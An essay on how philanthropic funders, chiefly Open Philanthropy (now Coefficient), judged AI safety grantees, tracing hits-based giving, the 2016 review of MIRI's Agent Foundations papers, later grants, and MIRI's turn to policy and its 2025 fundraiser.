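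He concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This mattered because a lack of expert endorsement counts against an argument only if experts have examined it. Suppose a donor gives SI's argument a 50% chance of being sound, and that experts who examine it would endorse a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. If they have examined it and endorsed nothing, the chance that it is sound falls to 18%. If they have never looked at it, the chance stays at 50%.

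Karnofsky still valued outside opinion, though. Russell's agreement was the kind of outside support he had asked for in 2012, but it applied to the problem and not to any particular team. Karnofsky made a more modest claim about the team, writing that MIRI had improved its operations and become more focused.

He also changed his mind about what achievements prove. He had once suspected that his liking for this community's style of argument was a weakness, and had tried to become more like people with solid accomplishments. He expected learning more to bring him closer to conventional wisdom, but it brought him closer to the community's views. He came to think that successful people were often too busy to consider unfamiliar questions carefully, and that their good mental habits could not make up for this. A funder who agrees will give more weight to how long and how well an applicant has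 thought about AI risk, and less to achievements in other fields.

### The lessons he took from history

Karnofsky at first believed that people rarely do much good by reasoning alone. He thought they had to try something, see how it went, and adjust many times, or compete with others until the better ideas won. His reading of history made him less strict about this.

GiveWell Labs began by looking through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy. Many involved less feedback than Karnofsky expected and went much as the donor had planned. He also pointed to Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the American defence research agency DARPA, which he thought had produced great value through risky long-term investment with little competition or accountability. His favourite individual example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to argue for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for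 women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts when most people found such views repugnant.

The obvious objection is survivorship bias. People remember Bentham and Bell Labs because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the confident reasoners and lavishly funded laboratories that failed. Karnofsky answered that the philanthropic successes came from a handful of the largest and most prominent foundations, so they could not be a lucky few out of an enormous number. He made a similar point about scientists, many of whom had contributed to several unrelated fields, as the philosopher Immanuel Kant did to astronomy. When Karnofsky checked how often famous scientists had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, he found fewer cases than he expected.

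Karnofsky's answer works better for foundations than for individual grants. If most big foundations had at least one enormous success, a large and patient funder has a fair chance of one too. But a foundation makes many grants, and its successes don't show how many failures it paid for or whether it could tell beforehand which grants would succeed. Reading up on scientists' views on subjects they were not famous for is a better test, because fame in one field doesn't guarantee being right in another. Karnofsky admitted he had kept no good records of this reading. Bentham is weaker evidence, since modern readers judge his foresight by values he helped to spread.

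GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* concluded that finding out how often donors succeed in changing policy could take an enormous, long-term effort. After Karnofsky set out his approach to risky grants, one reader offered $1,500 for a study of the question in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*.

Karnofsky kept much of his old view. He still thought that feedback was powerful, that funders should be more careful without it, and that even the people who most impressed him in the effective altruism community (people trying to do as much good as they can) gave it too little weight. He thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He still considered GiveWell's top charities a highly defensible choice for donors with little time to investigate. He also thought a reader could reasonably remain unconvinced by his account.

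### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky turns this outlook into a method in his 2016 Open Philanthropy essay on hits-based giving, arguing that a funder should be willing to support work that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

Karnofsky took his model partly from venture capital and partly from a few famous gifts. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky argued that neither donor had a clear reason to expect success. McCormick's money also made such a difference because her cause was so controversial that governments and other funders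 stayed away.

Karnofsky used these cases to identify the funding habits that would have prevented them. A funder who insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded. One who follows expert consensus can't fund the early work that changes it. Committees are also a problem, because a compromise among people with different perspectives is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary. He therefore wanted the best-informed person on each subject to make most of the decisions. In 2016 he and Cari Tuna still had to approve every grant, but they planned to question staff less closely as trust grew. He also preferred giving strong leaders money with few or no conditions over hiring unremarkable people to carry out a plan the funder liked.

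All this depends on deep knowledge of the field. Staff have to learn its literature, organisations and people, or build a trusting relationship with someone who has. Otherwise they will be drawn to projects that look exciting but that better-informed funders have already rejected for good reasons. Staff should consider both the worst plausible outcome of a project and the best, and look hard for counterarguments.

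Karnofsky expected outsiders to see the funder as overconfident, poorly informed and shut inside a circle of like-minded friends, and he conceded that they might sometimes be right. But he thought some of the best grants would be recommended by friends and attract little interest from anyone else, so he refused to rule such grants out. He proposed safeguards, such as disclosing personal connections to decision-makers and consulting staff who had none.

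Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient, used to think that a funder should back either proven programmes or very risky ones, and nothing in between. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had since decided good grants can be found anywhere along that range, including in policy advocacy and scientific research.

### When the funder cannot tell good bets from bad

An unpopular idea with little evidence behind it may prove as important as the contraceptive pill, but it is more likely to be a bad idea. The two look the same to an outsider, so how well the method works depends on the funder's ability to tell them apart.

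Suppose a funder can make 20 grants of $1 million each. A proven programme would prevent 500 deaths per $1 million, or 10,000 in all. The funder could instead choose from a pool of risky projects, each of which would either prevent 5,000 deaths or do nothing. One project in five is promising, with a 20% chance of success, and each of the others has a 1% chance.

| How the funder chooses | Expected successes out of 20 | Expected deaths prevented | Chance of at least one success |
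|---|---|---|---|
| Promising projects only | 4 | 20,000 | 99% |
| At random | 0.96 | 4,800 | 63% |
| Proven programme | – | 10,000 | – |

A funder that picks only promising projects will do twice as much good as the proven programme, even though 16 of its 20 grants will fail. Picking at random does less than half as much good as the proven programme. To match that programme, a funder must give about 47% of its grants to promising projects, which make up only 20% of the pool.

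The last column shows that a funder choosing at random still has a 63% chance of at least one success. One famous success is therefore weak evidence that a funder chooses well. AI safety funders are in a worse position because they have to decide for themselves what counts as a success.

### How grantmakers judge teams in 2026

Few people make these judgements. In March, Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He had just left the funder Coefficient after two and a half years. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran SI when Karnofsky criticised it, is now a managing director at Coefficient.

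A grantmaker usually starts with what the applicants say about themselves. Since applicants have a reason to exaggerate, grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with them and to neutral experts who can judge their output. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers then decide mostly by personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They seldom calculate the cost-effectiveness of a whole grant, but they do use rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass Congress. Hazell agrees that grantmakers in global health and animal welfare rely more on numbers.

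For any project, grantmakers want to know whether the team is well organised, whether its ideas make sense, and how much supervision it will need. They also have to decide how to weigh bad news. For instance, an applicant's last project may have collapsed because he screamed at his staff, but he has since had anger management training and seems to get on with his new team. Other qualities matter only for particular jobs. 80,000 Hours often heard that someone would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". That may be a fair prediction about a lobbyist, but a grantmaker could also form that impression in five minutes and never check it.

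Grantmakers can change the terms of a proposal instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of a project and shrink another, or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. This is more restrictive than Karnofsky's ideal of supporting strong leaders without conditions.

Coefficient is also relying less on applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), explained that his team increasingly looks for a gap in the field, sketches an organisation that would fill it, and recruits a founder. The team closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. An organisation created this way has no record, so the funder can judge only the founder. Because the funder thought of the plan, it is also less detached in judging it.

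One suggestion for making the task easier is to judge the plan separately from the person. *What's wrong with grantmaking* gives the example of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, whether or not the writer wants to run the project. The institute then helps find a leader and funders. A grantmaker who already knows the plan is good only has to judge whether this person can carry it out. This separation is less useful if, as Karnofsky thought, the most valuable ideas belong to people with a perspective that few others share.

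### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early funding have become more impatient as AI has advanced. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of the leading AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated within a year or two. If they are right, an organisation that spends three years proving itself may be ready too late. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

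Funders who delay can also lose the people they want to back. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have meant no grant and no organisation.

The strength of these arguments depends on how well a funder can pick good teams before results exist. Suppose one new team in three is good, the rest achieve nothing, and two years of results would show which is which. A funder who cannot tell them apart today would make three times as many good grants by waiting, so it should wait unless the delay reduces the value of a good grant by more than two-thirds. If two-thirds of its grants would already go to good teams, it should wait only if the delay reduces that value by less than one-third. Fast progress in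 AI is therefore a stronger reason to fund early for a funder who can already choose well than for one who is guessing.

The calculation assumes that someone else pays the teams for those two years. If nobody does, they never produce the results the funder is waiting for. A small first grant is one way to avoid this. In 2019 Coefficient, under its old name, gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The project had no permanent full-time staff, and its first group had five fellows. It became MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, so many alumni might have found such work anyway, but it has still grown far more than one would expect of a $250,000 side project.

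Small grants can also test a method. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, when other funders doubted they were worthwhile. The team wanted to learn whether the videos could work. It went on funding Miles, whose videos have reached hundreds of thousands of people.

Even people who accept the need for speed disagree about how carefully to investigate. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the writer Scott Alexander noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two investigating, then give away millions of dollars on the common-sense view that certain organisations are good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this is easy, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm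 if it is hard.

Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a wider range of donors or waiting in Coefficient's queue. He added that he knew things about some of the other fund's grantees that made him doubtful, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have chosen them. When another commenter asked why Coefficient did not investigate less rigorously, Hazell said that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already less rigorous than a year before. Lawsen's *More on Deferral* likewise describes big changes inside Coefficient to make it faster and less bureaucratic.

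### Hoffman's objection

If funders back people before results exist, somebody should eventually check the results. Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued in *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017) that this was not happening. He began with a story about a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart to fill with stickers she earned for good behaviour. One morning they found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting them to be proud.

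Hoffman thought GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were doing something similar with trust. GiveWell measured its own impact by visits to its website and the money donors gave on its advice, which showed how much people trusted it, not whether they were right to. It then used its reputation to move into areas where outsiders could check less, first with GiveWell Labs and then with Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, then its largest grant outside GiveWell's top charities, and Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Hoffman thought Karnofsky was now claiming to know better than the people he funded, without a record of results to support the claim. Hoffman also mentioned Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI, but they were not his central complaint.

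The same few people were by then recommending one another. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, had just launched four funds for donors who wanted experts to choose for them. Staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy managed all four, and one manager was also a trustee of the Centre, which his fund was allowed to support. Hoffman called this sort of arrangement a confidence game. He stressed that such games need not be dishonest and that some, such as the American state pension, are useful. He wanted funders to audit finished projects before asking for more trust. He accepted that this would slow good programmes, but thought that without it most of the money would go to worthless ones.

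His best evidence came from GiveWell's recommendations. VillageReach, a health charity in Mozambique, received over $2 million because GiveWell had estimated it could save a life for $1,000. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt that estimate but still counted the $2 million towards its own impact. It had also stopped commissioning outside reviews of its work in 2013.

Hoffman also complained that GiveWell had not closely analysed malaria rates where the Against Malaria Foundation handed out nets. A commenter called this unfair because malaria rates change for many reasons, and researchers run randomised trials because simple before-and-after comparisons mislead. Hoffman answered that an effect large enough to appear in trials should usually appear in a mass distribution too, and that he had seen no sign that anyone at GiveWell had calculated whether it would. The commenter's argument is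 stronger for nets, since trials had already tested whether they work. AI safety grants have no such trials to support them, so their funders cannot use the same defence.

Another reader replied that GiveWell had earned its reputation by publishing its reasoning, which let people judge the quality of its decisions. Hoffman agreed that this was a public service but pointed out that making work easy to audit is different from auditing it. The reader admitted that he had never thought to ask whether GiveWell had audited its work. Publication is also a weaker safeguard for hits-based giving. Karnofsky had warned that Open Philanthropy's explanations would often leave readers unsure whether a grant was wise.

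On the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's post, someone predicted that the four funds would stay honest because their managers would report successes and failures, and donors would leave if the results were poor. A year later a commenter checked the funds' pages and found only lists of grants and amounts.

Outsiders have now judged some of Coefficient's results. It was the first major philanthropic supporter of David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on protein design. The Nobel committee's independent judgment is good evidence that Coefficient's staff can spot a scientist early, but protein design has established experts, which Karnofsky believed AI risk lacked. In AI safety, large companies and government institutes also made their own judgments when they hired many MATS graduates. The OpenAI grant looks less successful. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post called it "fairly terrible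 with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong.

Much of the remaining evidence is private. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so he can only offer a few well-known examples and ask readers to trust him. He advises anyone seriously considering the job to ask grantmakers for more. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July 2026, was not satisfied by Coefficient's statement that recruiting founders had been a strong success. He expected such work to be very hard and would want to see its success rate before joining.

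## The view that experts should judge the work itself

Karnofsky had concluded that AI researchers rarely commented on MIRI's ideas because they had never examined them. A funder in that position can pay some researchers to examine the ideas. Open Philanthropy did so in 2016, before its first grant to MIRI, and published an unusually long account because it and many donors had found MIRI so hard to assess.

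Judging the work has several advantages over judging the people. Success in another field may not carry over to AI safety, and a friend's recommendation may reflect friendship, but anyone with the right training can check a proof. Unknown researchers get a fairer chance, since they have little to show except their work. An organisation can also answer a specific criticism of a paper, whereas SI could do little in 2012 about Karnofsky's impression that its staff were unremarkable. Finding suitable readers is hard, however. MIRI was outside mainstream academia and its research did not fit neatly into any subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to evaluate it.

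### What MIRI was working on

In 2013 MIRI turned to full-time mathematical research under a programme called Agent Foundations. The aim was to describe how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI's staff thought that engineers without such a description would make mistakes in designing a very powerful AI, that even small mistakes could be disastrous, and that there might be no chance to correct them.

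Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. Someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi should presumably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the correct digit must have a probability of 1 and the other nine 0. MIRI wanted a theory for reasoners with limited time to calculate.

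### How the review worked

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it found particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a large grant would mostly pay for more of them. Favouring recent work also avoided papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, an adviser on the review. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty. The other, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that can reason reliably about programs like itself.

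Christiano and three other technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, divided the first four papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It had trouble finding anyone with the background to evaluate Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, so that paper had only one outside reviewer.

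The fifth item, a result on "logical induction", had no outside reviewer. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation and wrote their own reviews.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make advanced AI safer, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff in the process. The lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, asked MIRI separately about its management, staffing and budget. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a full day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

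Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of the three finished papers, without the reviewers' names, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Donors could therefore read the criticism themselves.

### Relevance and progress

Open Philanthropy kept two questions apart: whether solving MIRI's problems would make AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made on them.

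The advisers generally doubted that the problems were crucial. Some thought solutions would be useful but hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had little potential to reduce the risk, compared with other research it might support. It called this conclusion particularly tentative, because some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable.

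Most reviewers thought the papers made technically nontrivial but unimpressive progress. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The draft on "optimal predictors" got very mixed reviews. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared everything it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they expected a supervised student to do substantially more in the same time.

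That comparison does not cover the same work as MIRI's 2015 spending of $1.65 million, though it looks damning beside that figure. The reviewers saw only some of the ten papers that, by MIRI's count, it put out on its research programmes between January 2015 and March 2016.

The doubt about relevance was the more serious of the two, although Open Philanthropy was less sure of it. A slow team can find a supervisor or take longer, but faster progress is worth nothing if the research has no bearing on the AI systems that people eventually build. The advisers also disagreed about relevance. Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. It's also possible that people who spend years on a subject are mostly those who found it promising from the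 start.

### Why MIRI got $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers and let MIRI stop worrying about fundraising. Open Philanthropy decided against it, mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because that came closest to signalling its view of MIRI. It expected to give similar amounts to some of the better academic groups.

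Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. Traditional funders were unlikely to support such unusual research, so the grant would matter a great deal if the research turned out to be better than it looked. MIRI also drew technical people into the field and thought harder than most about how standard approaches could go wrong. It had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals since 2001, when very few others were, and most of the advisers and decision-makers thought this alone deserved some support. A small part of the grant paid MIRI for its time, because its senior staff had put far more work into the review than charities usually do.

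Besides worrying about MIRI's mathematics, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI often communicated in undiplomatic ways that made AI researchers more dismissive of the risks, or afraid to be associated with them. Only one member of MIRI's staff, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

Nearly all the reasons for the grant were about MIRI's people, history or place in the field. The grant was small because of the five papers. Even a funder that had put this much effort into judging the work relied on its opinion of the organisation when deciding whether to give.

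### MIRI's reply

MIRI had predicted the result before the reviews came in. It told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the published reviews point by point. He agreed that neither of the two finished papers on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own. One gave a way of assigning probabilities that respects logic, so that the probabilities of two statements that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way of learning from patterns, such as how often each digit has turned up in pi so far. Surprisingly, simple versions of the two methods did not fit together. The attempt to combine them had led to logical induction,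 which Soares thought much more interesting than either.

Some of the criticism was specific enough for an outsider to follow. One reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not, and Soares admitted that their absence was a weakness. A reviewer also objected that the algorithm would take exponentially long to run. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing theories of ideal reasoning describe methods that no computer could carry out, so a method that a computer could in principle finish was an advance. A donor who knows some mathematics can form an opinion about that exchange, which few donors could do about a grantmaker's gut feeling about a team.

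Soares later explained how the selection of papers had gone wrong. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, and Soares listed the conflict between the two methods first. Each paper described only one method, so reviewers who read them separately could easily miss the point. Soares had told Beckstead that he put the chance of outside reviewers thinking a paper good on its own at only 8% for one and 20% for the other. He meant that the papers themselves revealed little about MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant only that the outsiders' reviews would reveal little, and they gave significant weight to their own advisers' reviews of the same papers. MIRI had also submitted a paper better suited to academic readers, but Open Philanthropy left it out because the paper did not meet its other criteria.

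Soares blamed himself for much of the confusion. He had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which particular failures the research would prevent, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote up his understanding halfway through, it was quite different from what Soares thought he had explained.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found it hard to imagine MIRI getting a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before and Dewey had given it 100 hours. The critic argued that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, it had little hope of convincing the wider AI community, whose cooperation it would need. The critic suggested that the research was not very good, which was a simpler explanation for Dewey's doubts than misunderstanding. Soares replied that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer results.

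MIRI deserves some credit for making its prediction in advance, because anyone can explain away a bad review afterwards. But the prediction would come true whether the research was good but hard to explain, or poor. If MIRI was right that reviewers could not tell the two apart, their reviews were not much evidence against its work, but they gave no reason for a larger grant either.

### Whether the verdict was unfair

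Some donors thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. One of them knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford and thought MIRI's output might match that of the most talented. This donor argued that the real achievement in a new field is to state the problems clearly, and that some solutions are not technically hard once that is done. The donor suspected that the reviewers had concentrated on the solutions.

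One of the reviewers answered that they had cared a great deal about how MIRI framed its problems, and quoted reviews to support this. In one, a reviewer had asked why the properties that MIRI's method guaranteed were the right ones to want. The donor accepted this but still disagreed with Open Philanthropy about how to treat an organisation that cannot clearly explain the value of its work. The donor gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy was more sceptical.

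The donor gave money to MIRI anyway, because it had recently missed a fundraising target while other approaches to AI safety were growing quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, also donated and reported a similar reaction to the review. He worked at Open Philanthropy by then but had played no part in the grant.

A member of MIRI's board raised a deeper objection. Research begins as one person's vague idea and, if it goes well, ends as work that a whole field recognises as valuable. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that nothing reaches that last stage in very young fields, because researchers do not yet agree on the foundations. If AI safety was that young in 2016, experts would disagree about good and bad programmes alike. The board member wanted researchers to have secure funding and follow their own judgement. This might suit a young field, but someone would still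 have to decide which researchers receive that funding.

In 2017 Dewey looked for a way to tell whether MIRI's unfamiliar style was to blame for its poor reception. AI researchers had taken up some of MIRI's other ideas, such as the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. The reviewers had also described the papers accurately, which he would not have expected if they were simply put off by the style. He therefore took their lack of interest in Agent Foundations seriously. But it worried him that few philosophers had adopted MIRI's work on decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy.

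Dewey gave Agent Foundations about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it matured and little other research addressed the problem. He cut this to 10% because he thought that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback would probably make Agent Foundations unnecessary. He still wanted some of this work to continue, since hardly anyone else would fund it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it.

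### One enthusiastic review

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in October 2017, about a year after the first grant, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) describes the first payment of $1.25 million as the largest single contribution MIRI had ever received.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's research, though its advisers remained sceptical on balance. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other grants in AI safety. It now aimed to cover about half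 of MIRI's budget.

In 2018 a reader asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated MIRI, and learned that the funder did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. The reader complained that Open Philanthropy had explained its first grant at length but had explained a later grant, more than seven times as large, only very briefly. The reader thought a panel should have made the judgement.

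Soares's forecast of 8% can be used to estimate how far one review should move a funder. Suppose an expert has an 8% chance of praising a piece of MIRI's work if the programme is sound and a 2% chance if it is not, and the funder initially considers sound and unsound equally likely. One unimpressed review would lower the chance that the programme is sound from 50% to 48%, whereas one enthusiastic review would raise it to 80%. It would take about 22 unimpressed reviews to cancel out the enthusiastic one. If praise is this rare, Open Philanthropy was right to give one enthusiastic reviewer more weight than several unimpressed ones.

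But a funder has to count every expert who read the work. If 20 did and only one was enthusiastic, the chance is about 55% rather than 80%. Open Philanthropy had searched for an enthusiast of this standing before and failed, so it had some unenthusiastic readers to include in the count.

A review of one result is also better evidence of the team's ability than of its programme's relevance. Logical induction could be excellent mathematics and still not help engineers make a neural network safe. That was the advisers' more serious doubt, and praise for a theorem did not remove it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not generally make such a grant based on one review, and it also relied on its existing good opinion of MIRI's thoughtfulness and history.

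One excellent review is a good reason to renew a grant early and to ask more experts about the same result, but a weaker reason to commit three years of funding at once. Open Philanthropy could have awarded $1.25 million for a year and made the other $2.5 million depend on two or three further reviews. The reviews would have cost very little by comparison, but MIRI would have had less financial security, and it wanted the money mostly for salaries.

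### Setting grants by committee

Open Philanthropy next changed how it set grant amounts. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read and discussed material from several large grantees. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees and could vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes.

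Averaging gives an enthusiast more influence than a majority vote would. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $6 million, a majority would settle on $1 million, but the average is $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose this method partly to keep room for individual judgement, in line with hits-based giving.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records the next grant to MIRI, which was $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up that November. The 2020 grant was $7,703,750. Each time, Open Philanthropy explained only that it saw roughly the same pros and cons as before and that the committee had decided the amount.

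While the 2017 and 2019 grants overlapped, MIRI received about $2.6 million a year, well above the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. The five grants, including $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, come to about $14.8 million.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had found it hard to understand each of the committee's grantees well enough to oversee them properly. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. For example, a donor would have been wrong to infer from the $7.7 million grant that another twelve reviewers had approved MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to specialist teams.

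### The research that nobody outside could read

By the time the committee first voted, outside experts could no longer review MIRI's newest work as they had in 2016. MIRI had begun a different, engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, and in 2018 it decided to keep new research private by default. It was concerned that others might use published advances to build dangerous AI sooner, which was much the same reason SI's staff had given Karnofsky in 2011.

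In December 2020, the year of Open Philanthropy's largest grant, Soares announced that this research push had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. A MIRI employee later said the project was ambitious and had been the right bet, but had produced essentially nothing.

Hits-based funders expect failures, but they can usually learn from one by rereading the work and asking whether a good reviewer would have seen the problem. MIRI may have had good reasons for secrecy, but that secrecy made this very difficult for outsiders. A funder that wants to rely on experts could ask a secretive organisation to let a few of them read its private work in confidence. Open Philanthropy had already done something similar in 2016, when Dewey and Christiano heard the unpublished result on logical induction.

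### From research to campaigning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. In 2023, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, it prioritised policy and public communication. It no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and hoped governments would agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. Recent AI models had impressed its staff more than some of them expected, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously.

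The announcement included a dissenting argument that research was still what MIRI did best. One reader wondered whether people hired largely for their technical knowledge could do policy and outreach, which might need quite different skills. Open Philanthropy's advisers had not considered this in 2016 because they were judging a mathematics institute.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in 2024. In a comment beneath *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one supporter of the team recalled writing an open letter against the decision but not publishing it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter thought they would be better off raising their own money than working at an organisation that had little hope for their research.

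By the end of 2025, MIRI had two main teams, one for communication and one for governance, and did only a little technical research (MIRI, 2025). The governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and several members of Congress had told MIRI that it affected their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

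### The argument over the 2025 fundraiser

MIRI had not needed a fundraiser since 2019, and in 2024 it put one off for another year because it still had reserves for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). In December 2025 it asked for $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the last several years. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say how many hours they had taken and whether they were still running. An employee, speaking personally, replied that secrecy was not the main reason there was no such list. The employee said that MIRI wanted to be free to try many odd projects, most of which would fail, without justifying each one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product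 should give it less money.

The reader was not satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they showed about the team's competence for the next ones. Other charities with equally varied projects answered such questions. The employee named the book and Agent Foundations as clear successes and the later research push as a reasonable bet that failed. He or she thought MIRI was quite good at estimating a project's chances, but gave no figures and could not offer outsiders a good way to predict how future projects would go.

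The employee had a fair point that a detailed budget for past projects is little help in judging an experiment unlike any of them, but nobody had asked for a guarantee. If MIRI's staff were good at estimating chances, they could have shown donors some of their old estimates alongside the results. Without those, and with no outside experts reading the work, donors had little to rely on except their trust in MIRI.

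Another critic questioned whether Yudkowsky understood deep learning well enough to justify so much confidence in his warnings. The employee answered that the argument depends on how powerful an AI is and how hard it is to give it the right goals, whatever the underlying technology. Experts could review that claim, as reviewers examined the papers in 2016, although the employee noted that experts were split on the danger.

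The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

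MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz himself and does not mention Coefficient, so it may not be a new endorsement from the funder that reviewed MIRI in 2016. The two are closely linked, however. Smith reports that Moskovitz's fortune has supplied most of the money Coefficient has directed, and his foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Without a published explanation, other donors cannot know whether anyone evaluated MIRI's new work before he gave.

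MIRI has since grown quickly, and reported that its communications team had gone from 5 people to 13 by March (MIRI, 2026). In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service, and listed six new papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. In the autumn, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and AI executives called for a possible slowdown, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun.

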